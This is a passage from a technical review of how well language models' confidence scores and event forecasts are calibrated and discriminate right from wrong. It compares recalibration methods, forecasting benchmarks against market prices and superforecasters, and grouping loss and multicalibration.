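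Two results cast doubt on that reading. For Gemma 3 27B, the corresponding AUROC was only 0.62. When the researchers let GPT-4o decline to answer, it declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. With an AUROC of 0.90, accepting the same number of its most confident answers should give an accuracy of about 94%, assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

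These results don't contradict each other outright, because GPT-4o's decisions to decline followed its token probabilities only loosely. But the 0.90 is weak evidence that GPT-4o's confidence can be used to identify its mistakes, because it may measure something easier, such as how well the probabilities separate the correct option from the other three.

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked twelve open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters whether one variable directly causes another. They checked the answers against six published causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow for each direct cause. For two models, they divided the logits for "Yes" and "No" by a range of temperatures. Higher temperatures reduced the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-4-31B, whose raw probabilities were overconfident. Qwen2.5-72B's ECE and Brier score changed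 less. AUROC stayed almost the same for both models, as expected, because temperature doesn't change how answers rank by confidence when there are only two options.

Averaged over the five largest models, raw token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.582 and stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.448. Agreement among the answers to five different prompts did better, at 0.772. It also had a much lower calibration error without any fitted correction (0.016, against 0.217 for token probabilities and 0.205 for stated confidence). These errors are averages of squared gaps, so they are not comparable with the ECE values from other studies.

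Kumar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods, but their test could not have found one. With six graphs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/32, and correcting for the six comparisons among four methods raises it to 0.1875, the lowest value they report. The advantage of agreement may well be real, but six graphs are too few to establish it with this test.

### Why AUROC appeared to fall

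*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the rule that a strictly increasing formula leaves AUROC unchanged. It proposes a training method and compares it with ordinary recalibration. The researchers gave four small models 2,000 questions, 500 each from ARC, TruthfulQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU and the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K. The table shows how Platt scaling affected the models' stated confidence. The skill figures compare the published Brier scores with those from always predicting the base rate.

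| Model | Raw skill | Skill after Platt scaling | ECE after Platt scaling | Raw AUROC | AUROC after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | −20% | 0% | 0.021 | 0.510 | 0.481 |
| Gemma 2-2B | −26% | 0% | 0.035 | 0.558 | 0.550 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | −24% | 3% | 0.052 | 0.600 | 0.585 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | −13% | 10% | 0.063 | 0.684 | 0.677 |

For two of the models, recalibration took confidence scores from doing much worse than the base rate to only matching it, much as EMOS did with the African rain forecasts. Ranking the four models by ECE gives the opposite order to ranking them by skill. Llama 3.2-3B has the lowest ECE because Platt scaling compressed all its scores to between 0.56 and 0.61, close to its overall accuracy of 57.6%.

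Squeezing scores together does not change their order, so it does not explain the drop in AUROC from 0.510 to 0.481. Hedna and colleagues nevertheless call such losses an inherent downside of recalibrating overconfident models. A negative slope would reverse the order, but that would give an AUROC of 0.490, not 0.481. Ties caused by rounding would normally move the AUROC towards 0.5.

The most likely cause is that the researchers used five formulas rather than one. In five-fold cross-validation, they divided the 2,000 answers into five groups of 400 and recalibrated each group with a formula fitted on the other four. If a group happens to contain more correct answers than average, the other four contain fewer, so the formula fitted on them gives that group lower scores.

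If the stated confidence contains no information, each formula just returns the share of correct answers in the groups used to fit it.

| Group | Share correct | Score from the other four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 58.25% |
| 2 | 56% | 58.00% |
| 3 | 58% | 57.50% |
| 4 | 59% | 57.25% |
| 5 | 60% | 57.00% |

The least accurate group gets the highest score. The AUROC across all 2,000 answers is 0.479, whereas a single formula would have left it at 0.5. Chance often produces differences this large between groups of 400.

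This explanation also fits temperature scaling, which lowered Llama 3.2-3B's AUROC slightly, from 0.510 to 0.504. A single temperature could not have lowered it, but five different temperatures can shift the groups relative to one another. The explanation remains an inference because the published results for Platt scaling do not include the five slopes. A developer would ordinarily apply one formula to every new answer, so this loss would not occur.

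### New questions

The ECE values above come from test questions of the same kind as those used for fitting. In a harder test, Torrielli and colleagues fitted the formulas on ten of the secret words and tested them on the other ten. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Confidence score | Raw AUROC | ECE after Platt scaling, random halves | Raw ECE, new words | ECE after Platt scaling, new words |
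|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.516 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.219 |
| Probability of "very high" | 0.812 | 0.026 | 0.525 | 0.152 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.840 | 0.018 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Agreement | 0.829 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| Forced choice | 0.940 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.040 |

Recalibration still helped most of the scores, but the errors were much larger than with random halves. For the agreement score, the fitted formula was worse than no correction.

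The new words were harder. The written confidence was almost always close to 100, so its raw error implies that about 52% of the answers were correct for the words used in fitting and about 31% for the new words. Platt scaling changed the written confidence to a nearly constant 52%, which was about 21 percentage points too high for the new words.

Forced choice lost less of its calibration, probably because it discriminated better. If a score tends to be lower when an answer is wrong, its average falls when the questions get harder, so it partly tracks the drop in accuracy, which a constant score cannot do. Good discrimination did not always preserve calibration, though. For Gemma-2-9B, forced choice had an AUROC of 0.922 but an ECE of 0.097 on new words after Platt scaling.

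For Qwen3.6-27B, the two sets of words happened to be almost equally hard, and even the written number had an ECE of only 0.035 on the new words. The researchers divided the words at random only once, so a different division could change all these figures considerably.

A formula fitted on a mixture of tasks can also be wrong for each of them. In the study by Hedna and colleagues, Llama 3.2-3B's scores after Platt scaling were all between 0.56 and 0.61, but the model was right on 72.6% of the ARC questions and 47.2% of the GSM8K problems. Its scores were therefore at least 11 percentage points too low on ARC and at least 8 too high on GSM8K. The overall ECE was still only 0.021 because these errors cancel when answers from different tasks fall into the same bin.

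A single slope could not have suited all four tasks either, because raw AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.61 on three of them but 0.301 on TruthfulQA, where the model's stated confidence was usually higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

Shen's fitted temperatures differ just as widely between tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. Using the ARC temperature on TruthfulQA would barely change the scores, leaving the ECE at about 0.21 instead of the 0.08 reached with a temperature of 8.94.

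Shen also tried sharing temperatures across the 14 combinations of model and task in which temperature scaling had not hit its limit. Their average ECE was 0.224 before recalibration, 0.157 with a single temperature for all of them, and 0.155 with one for each task. Fitting a separate temperature for each combination reduced it to 0.072, so sharing temperatures gave less than half of that improvement.

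Thresholds did not transfer well between datasets either. For five models, Shen chose a threshold on ARC to keep the error rate within 20%, then used it on TruthfulQA after refitting the temperature there. Four models exceeded the limit, by 0.9 to 29.9 percentage points, and none of the fifth model's answers met the threshold.

### New prompts and new models

Changing the prompt can alter the raw scores so much that an old correction becomes useless. Kumar and colleagues measured calibration separately for each of their five prompts. The table compares two of those prompts for one model, Gemma-4-E4B, on the medical graph Hepar2. The first prompt describes the variables, and the second asks for brief reasoning before the answer. The calibration errors are again based on squared gaps.

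| Prompt | Stated confidence: error | Stated confidence: AUROC | Token probabilities: error | Token probabilities: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable descriptions | 0.548 | 0.132 | 0.006 | 0.725 |
| Brief reasoning first | 0.037 | 0.423 | 0.932 | 0.500 |

With the first prompt, the token probabilities need almost no correction. A developer who switched to the second prompt without checking would get scores close to 1 for answers that were nearly always wrong. Stated confidence, by contrast, was much better calibrated with the second prompt than with the first.

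The AUROC of 0.132 is probably so low because the model gave the wrong probability. The prompt called for confidence in the answer, but the numbers look like estimates of the chance that a causal link exists, which would be low when "No" is correct. Platt scaling with a negative slope would raise the AUROC to 0.868, an excellent result, but only if the model kept making the same error.

Rewording a prompt can also change discrimination. When Shen reworded the TruthfulQA prompt for three models, recalibration again brought the ECE down to 0.09 or less. But the AUROC values were between 0.54 and 0.58, whereas Qwen2.5-14B had reached 0.629 with the original wording. The experiment suggests recalibration works with more than one prompt, but it does not test whether a formula fitted with the old wording would work with the new one.

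Replacing the model raises the same problem. If a developer replaced Qwen2.5-3B with Qwen2.5-7B and kept the old Platt formula, the scores on ARC would be roughly 13 percentage points too low, based on Shen's results. Both models state high confidence, so the formula would continue to give scores near 0.75, the smaller model's accuracy, but the larger model is right 87.9% of the time.

Agreement among sampled answers has a similar weakness, because its calibration depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. Torrielli and colleagues got the best calibration for Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1.0, but Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.177 at that temperature, compared with 0.040 at 1.75.

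The researchers chose each oracle's sampling temperature by matching the average agreement to the accuracy on a few labelled words. Five words, with 300 questions each, were enough to bring the expected calibration error (ECE) on the remaining words close to the lowest they found. For Gemma-3-27B, the ECE was 0.124, compared with 0.117 at the best temperature they tried.

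## Language models as forecasters, measured against base rates

A constant base rate serves as the baseline for language models' forecasts of real events, as climatology does for weather forecasts. In a 2026 test, four Claude models without access to news beat that baseline by 11% to 15%, and perfect recalibration would add only a few percentage points. Systems that search for news do much better, and some now forecast about as well as skilled people.

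The probability here is the chance that an event will happen, not the chance that an answer is correct. Many of the questions come from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. A price of 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies a chance of roughly 70%.

### Six models and 3,000 questions

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets on subjects such as politics, sport, weather and cryptocurrency. The models saw only the text of each question, without search results or market prices. The paper also scored a baseline that gives every question the same probability, the overall share of Yes outcomes. The table covers the half of the questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025.

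| Model | Release date given | Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.186 | 0.216 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | December 2025 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | November 2025 | 0.192 | 0.216 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 0.234 | 0.216 | −8% |

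All four Claude models clearly beat the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B's small advantage could easily be luck, and Qwen2.5-7B did clearly worse than the base rate. Newer Claude versions were no better than older ones. On the same questions, Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a small but statistically significant difference.

The researchers chose 30 June 2025 so that the Claude models could not have learned the outcomes in training. But they also say that Sonnet 4.6's training data run to January 2026, a month after the release date they give for it. About 42% of its questions in this period resolved before that cutoff, so it could have learned those outcomes, compared with only about 3% for Opus 4.6. If Sonnet 4.6 remembered any outcomes, this helped it little, because it scored no better than Sonnet 4.5.

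Other models have done worse. Li and colleagues cite Lukas Nel's KalshiBench (2025), which tested frontier models of the time on 300 Kalshi questions. The models were overconfident, and most scored worse than the base rate.

### How much recalibration could add

Li and colleagues also split the Brier score into Murphy's three terms for a model they identify only as "Opus". The last three rows of the table can be calculated from the first four.

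| | Questions resolved by the end of 2024 | Questions resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Brier score if perfectly recalibrated | 0.185 | 0.181 |
| Skill | 11% | 10% |
| Skill if perfectly recalibrated | 21% | 16% |

On the newer questions, perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181 and raise skill from about 10% to 16%. The uncertainty term of 0.215 means that the less common outcome, presumably Yes, happened about 31% of the time. With a resolution of 0.034, the model discriminates about as well as a calibrated forecaster who gives half the questions a 13% chance and the other half a 50% chance, which is useful but leaves most outcomes uncertain.

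The 95% interval for resolution runs from 0.027 to 0.045, which puts the ceiling on skill between 13% and 21%. A real formula would fall somewhat short of the ceiling because a developer has to fit it on past questions.

The model's raw skill was almost the same in the two periods. On the older questions, which it could have read about in training, it was better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, but worse calibration offset that advantage. Recalibration would therefore have helped more on those questions than on questions about events that were still to come when the model was trained.

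Even 16% may overstate the model's skill, because the reference is a single base rate for all subjects. A separate base rate for each subject would be closer to the local climatology in the African rainfall studies. Suppose each subject's share of Yes outcomes typically differs from the overall share by 10 percentage points. Someone who simply forecast the subject's share for every question would have a resolution of 0.01, almost a third of Opus's.

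The scores vary widely by subject. Three Claude models had Brier scores of 0.123 to 0.129 on weather questions and 0.195 to 0.208 on sport questions. Without the base rate for each subject, these figures don't show that the models are better at weather, because a model can get a low Brier score on rare events just by always giving them a low probability. Some categories are also very small. There were only 34 geopolitics questions, on which Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

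### Better calibrated than the market

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models much more information. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, supplied news from a web search and current prices on Kalshi. It covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, about three-quarters of them in sport. The researchers left out forecasts from the last three hours before an outcome, when access to live news matters most. The table shows the five models they highlight out of 23, all from 2025.

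| Forecast | Released | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 0.219 | 0.060 |

All five models had a lower ECE than the market, but only GPT-5 had a lower Brier score, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. Any model could have matched the market's Brier score by repeating the market price given in its prompt.

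Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ECE of all, but its Brier score was 0.007 worse than the market's. The uncertainty term in the Brier score is the same for all forecasts of the same events, so the shortfall probably comes from lower resolution. This inference is inexact because ECE averages absolute rather than squared gaps, and the Brier score here weights every event equally, regardless of how many contracts it includes.

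Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market improved faster as the outcome approached.

### Fitting Platt scaling on earlier events

Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tested recalibration under realistic conditions by fitting formulas on earlier events and applying them to later ones. They fitted the formulas on 1,917 questions from Polymarket and the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved between April and July 2025, then tested them on 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026.

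| Model | Released | Raw Brier score | Brier score after Platt scaling | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.655 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.164 | 0.094 | 0.633 |

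Platt scaling improved every model's Brier score by 10% to 18% and did not change AUROC. Part of that improvement only narrowed the gap with a constant forecast of the base rate. After Platt scaling, Qwen3-8B's forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 82% of the questions, despite its weak AUROC. This suggests that nearly all its forecasts were below 50% and that roughly 18% of the events happened. If so, a constant forecast of 18% would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, and recalibration took Qwen3-8B from much worse than that forecast to about equal, and Claude Sonnet 4 from about equal to moderately better.

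The human crowd's average forecast was far better, with a Brier score of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.958. Platt scaling closed only a fifth of the gap in Brier score between Claude Sonnet 4 and the crowd. The crowd had an advantage because it could follow the news, while every question resolved after the models' training data ended.

When Dai and colleagues applied the same formulas to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, calibration got worse. Qwen3-32B's ECE rose from 0.097 to 0.148 and its Brier score from 0.238 to 0.251. Qwen3-8B's ECE rose from 0.116 to 0.146, and its Brier score stayed at 0.258. After recalibration, both models had worse Brier scores than always forecasting 50%, which scores 0.25.

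A change in the base rate is the likely cause. The models' forecasts fell on the right side of 50% for only about 60% of the Kalshi questions, so Yes and No outcomes were probably much closer to equal. A formula fitted to data with few Yes outcomes will then push probabilities too low.

The researchers' own method performed better. They trained a small language model (1 billion parameters) to read each question along with the original forecast and produce a new probability. Its training data included human forecasts as well as outcomes. On Kalshi, it lowered Qwen3-32B's Brier score to 0.228 and its ECE to 0.059. Because it uses the question as well as the forecast, it could also raise Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on the main test, from 0.723 to 0.742.

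### A fixed correction that helped one system and hurt another

Some forecasts have the opposite fault and stay too close to 50%. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, found this in a system whose agents each search for news and make a forecast of their own. They corrected the average of ten such forecasts with a formula that has no fitted numbers:

new log odds = √3 × old log odds

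This is Platt scaling with a slope of about 1.73 and no intercept. It turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. The researchers took the slope from earlier work on combining human forecasts to avoid fitting it to their own test questions.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that asks people and AI systems about future events, the formula lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 using a reasonable guess at the slope. Platt scaling with a slope fitted on a different collection of questions lowered it only to 0.1104, and isotonic regression fitted in the same way lowered it only to 0.1134.

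A year later, the same formula made another system's forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied it to forecasts from GPT-5.1, a model released in November 2025, with access to news search. The Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542 on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench rounds between May and July 2026.

Whether the formula helps depends on how often the forecast events happen. The formula changes a forecast of 70% to 81%. If events given a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, the change raises the expected Brier score by about 0.013, but if they happen 80% of the time, it lowers the score by about 0.010. The break-even point is halfway between the old and new forecasts, at about 76%. On balance, GPT-5.1's forecasts were already extreme enough.

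Averaging may explain much of the difference between the two results. Alur and colleagues corrected the average of ten forecasts, while Yuan and colleagues corrected single ones. Suppose an event has a 50% base rate, and two forecasters each find a different piece of evidence that raises the chance to 70%. If the evidence is independent, the chance given both pieces is about 84%, but the average forecast is still 70%. Averages of well-informed forecasts therefore tend to need stretching toward 0% or 100%, while single forecasts may not.

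Other possible causes are that GPT-5.1 is a newer model, that the questions were different, and that its prompt asked for calibrated forecasts and warned of a penalty for overconfidence. Nobody has varied these one at a time. It therefore makes sense to check the direction of the error on recent questions before correcting it, even when the same formula worked for a similar system.

Averaging ten of GPT-5.1's forecasts was much more effective than stretching one, and lowered the Brier score to 0.1417. Yuan and colleagues lowered it slightly further, to 0.1375, with a method that also uses related questions, but the difference from the ten-forecast average was not statistically significant. If the original question is whether a candidate will win by at least 5%, a related one might be whether the margin will be at least 1%, which must be at least as likely. A second model, fine-tuned from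 Qwen3.6-35B (April 2026), takes the forecasts and their written reasoning as input and revises the probabilities together. Without the reasoning, the score rose to 0.1476, so most of the gain came from evidence that the original probabilities left out.

### Adding a language model to an outside forecast

A good probability, such as a market price, often already exists. A developer can recalibrate that probability alone or combine it with a language model's forecast. The combination can be better even if the model is the weaker forecaster.

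Suppose a market gives 200 events a 70% chance each. A model gives 100 of them a 50% chance and the other 100 a 90% chance. 65% of the first group and 75% of the second happen. The model's forecasts are 15 percentage points off in both groups, and the market's are 5 points off. But moving a quarter of the way from the market's forecast to the model's gives exactly 65% and 75%. Recalibrating the market's forecasts alone could not separate the two groups, because the market gives every event the same chance.

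Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out the general rule. If g is the outside forecast, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, the combined forecast is

g + λ(f − g)

and the best weight λ is

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] ÷ E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The weight is positive if the model tends to be higher than the outside forecast when that forecast is too low, and lower when it is too high. If the model's disagreements have no such relationship with the outside forecast's errors, the best weight is zero.

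The researchers built a "gate" that estimates such weights from questions that have already resolved. It fits one set of weights for all sources and a separate set for each source, such as Polymarket. The more past questions a source has, the more the gate relies on that source's own weights. It then recalibrates the result with isotonic regression. Four open models made forecasts without search and without seeing the outside probability: Llama 3.1-8B (July 2024), Llama 3.3-70B (December 2024), and gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b (both August 2025). The table gives results for 4,974 questions.

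| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best language model alone | 0.0946 |
| Outside probability with Platt scaling | 0.0757 |
| Outside probability with isotonic regression | 0.0756 |
| Gate, outside probability and four models | 0.0732 |

The best model was 25% worse than the recalibrated outside probability, but adding the models' forecasts to that probability improved it by about 3%. Because the outside probability had already been recalibrated, the improvement came from information in the models' forecasts.

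The gain depended on the quality of the outside forecast. On Polymarket, the gate lowered the Brier score only from 0.0601 to 0.0597, which could be chance. On Manifold, a market where people mostly bet play money, it lowered the score from 0.0731 to 0.0694. The models' combined weight averaged 0.20 among the markets and forecasting crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 among those with the most. A large crowd has probably already used most of the information a language model has.

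Showing models the outside probability first cut the possible gain from combining their forecasts with it by about half, presumably because the models moved towards it. In a later test on 1,173 held-out questions, the gate's gain was similar in size (0.0023) but no longer statistically significant.

Alur and colleagues found the same pattern with a stronger system. On 1,610 forecasts for actively traded markets in spring 2025, the market price scored 0.111 and their forecaster 0.126. An average of the two that gave their forecaster about a third of the weight scored 0.106.

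### Systems with search in 2026

Access to news can make a much bigger difference than any recalibration formula. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets whose outcomes nobody yet knew, so its searches could not have turned up the answers. On the small sample of 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 with search, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Without search it scored 0.361, far worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

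ForecastBench compares such systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the best AI score improved from 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) to 0.102 for a preview of Grok 4.20 a year later, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with them by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news and combines several models.

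Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the benchmark compares people and machines on different questions and adjusts statistically for their difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

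A tournament with current human forecasts supports the same conclusion as ForecastBench. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters at Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Most of the top results came from specialised systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind them.

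The comparison with superforecasters does not show how much these systems improve on the forecasts they are given. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants receive the price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices in *The Copier Line*. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price on the due date, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

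That test is slightly unfair, because the price on the due date reflects ten more days of news than the price the entrants received. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than they would have by copying the price they received.

ForecastBench also runs its own simpler setups twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. On its index from 0 to 100, always saying 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. With the price, these setups typically scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating the price. Without it, they scored 51.5. Always forecasting the base rate scores 50 when Yes and No outcomes are equally common and more otherwise, so these models had little or no skill of their own on market questions.

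## Where better discrimination comes from

A new confidence score needs information that the old score left out if it is to separate right answers from wrong ones more clearly. That information can come from the topic of the question, the model's internal activations, extra sampled answers or further training. Deep ensembles and the neural network for African rain also used information missing from the original forecast. But some new scores look much better than the old ones mainly because they are better calibrated, and ordinary recalibration of the old scores would have produced nearly the same improvement.

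### Grouping loss

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.70. Half of them name the capitals of US states, and 95% of those are correct. The other half cite academic papers, and 45% of those are correct. Overall, 700 answers are correct, so the score is calibrated, but it is 25 percentage points too low for the capitals and 25 points too high for the citations. The two topics come from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024), which points out that even perfect calibration allows such errors.

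Grouping loss measures the cost of giving the same score to answers with different chances of being correct. Let s be an answer's score, r(s) the share of answers with that score that are correct, and q the answer's own chance of being correct. With E as the average over all answers,

Brier score = E[(s − r(s))²] + E[(r(s) − q)²] + E[q(1 − q)]

The first term is miscalibration, which is the same as Murphy's reliability term. The second is the grouping loss, which equals the average variance of q among answers that share a score. The third is the irreducible loss, which remains even if the score equals q. In the example, miscalibration is zero, grouping loss is 0.25² = 0.0625, and irreducible loss is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.1475, for a total of 0.21.

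Grouping loss is also the resolution that the score fails to capture:

uncertainty = resolution + grouping loss + irreducible loss

If the answers stay the same, reducing grouping loss raises resolution by the same amount. For example, a developer who knows the topic of each question can replace a confidence score of 0.70 with 0.95 for questions about capitals and 0.45 for questions about citations.

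| | 0.70 for every answer | 0.95 or 0.45, by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.2100 | 0.1475 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping loss | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Skill against the base rate | 0% | 30% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.798 |

Someone who rechecks the 500 citations will now find 275 of the 300 mistakes, compared with about 150 if they recheck 500 answers chosen at random. As with the separate formulas for trivia and dates, the gain comes from information about the topic. A formula with this second input is a new predictor of correctness, even if the developer fits it on the same labelled cases and calls it recalibration.

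### What counts as irreducible

The irreducible loss depends on what information q takes into account. If q reflects only the topic, 0.1475 of the loss in the example is irreducible. But a specific answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so its "probability" of being correct may be either 0 or 1, as Detommaso and colleagues note. In that case, none of the loss is irreducible, and all 0.21 is grouping loss that a sufficiently well-informed score could remove.

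*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) generalizes this to any proper score. Each additional level of information moves some loss from the irreducible term to the grouping term. Recalibration can reduce only miscalibration. Reducing grouping loss requires a confidence score that keeps more of the available information, and reducing irreducible loss requires new information. If the average of −ln p replaces the Brier score, the grouping term equals the information the inputs contain about the outcome beyond what the confidence score contains.

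*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) adds a term for the resolution lost when a non-decreasing formula merges scores. In the earlier example with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, isotonic regression caused an extra loss of 0.006.

### Estimating grouping loss

Meelis Kull and Peter Flach separated grouping loss from the rest of the score in 2015, but q can't be observed directly, so for some years researchers had no general way to measure grouping loss. In *Beyond Calibration* (2022), Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux found a way to estimate a lower bound by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing accuracy across regions for predictions with the same confidence. Suppose half of the predictions made at 0.7 confidence fall in a region where 60% of them are correct, and the other half in a region where 80% are. The grouping loss among these predictions is then at least 0.1² = 0.01. It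 may be higher, because q can also vary within each region.

The raw estimate tends to be too high because small regions differ by chance and because binning puts different scores together, which makes the answers in a bin look more varied. Perez-Lebel and colleagues corrected for both effects and found grouping loss in vision and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

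In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the estimator to small open language models. They asked the models for people's birth dates, the founders of businesses and the composers of songs, with roughly 10,000 questions of each kind. On birth dates, Mistral-7B's scores were close to calibrated overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

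They then compared one isotonic regression for all answers with a separate one for each of eight groups. A decision tree formed the groups from the model's internal representation of each question. The table covers the questions about composers. Some of the published Brier scores exceed 1, which is possible only if they sum the squared errors for both outcomes, so all the figures here are half the published ones.

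| Model and score | Measure | Raw | One formula | One formula per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence | Brier score | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-7B, agreement among answers | Brier score | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| | Grouping loss | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, agreement among answers | Brier score | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
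| | Grouping loss | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

A single formula removed nearly all the miscalibration but left the grouping loss in place, and for LLaMA-7B the estimated grouping loss almost doubled. Merged scores may explain part of that rise. Separate formulas for different groups brought the estimate close to zero, but this somewhat overstates the improvement because the estimator measures differences between groups similar to those used for the correction. The lower Brier scores are better evidence that discrimination improved.

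The gains from separate formulas were uneven. They barely changed the Brier score for Mistral-7B's agreement scores on birth dates, and separate formulas had no advantage in two tests with open-ended questions, one of them medical.

### Calibration within overlapping groups

A question can belong to several groups at once, such as "mathematics" and "high-school level". Fitting a separate formula for each group would then give the same answer two different scores. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for one score that is calibrated within all the groups together:

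E[y − s | s = p, answer in group g] = 0 for every score p and every group g

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Detommaso and colleagues describe an algorithm that approaches this goal step by step:

1. For every combination of group and score, calculate the gap between the score and the share of correct answers.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the answers.
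3. Shift the scores of those answers by the gap.
4. Repeat until the remaining gaps are within a chosen tolerance.

The algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds because each shift reduces the squared error on the fitting data. But some combinations contain very few answers, so it can fit chance patterns. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this problem by correcting wider ranges of scores, using a logistic curve instead of a constant shift, and stopping when the error on separate data no longer fell.

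The methods were tested on four language models from 2022 and 2023, using the P(True) score and groups formed by clustering similar questions. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Method | BigBench | MMLU | TriviaQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.280 | 0.377 |
| Logistic curve, score only | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.201 | 0.173 |
| Original multicalibration | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.208 | 0.190 |
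| Improved multicalibration | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.197 | 0.173 |
| Logistic curve, score and groups | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.198 | 0.173 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the ordinary logistic curve. Adding the groups improved the result by less than 2% on every dataset, and the original algorithm did worse than the logistic curve alone. A logistic curve with an extra term for each group did about as well as the improved algorithm, which is much more complicated. Grouping helps only as much as the groups differ in accuracy at the same score, and these groups apparently differed little.

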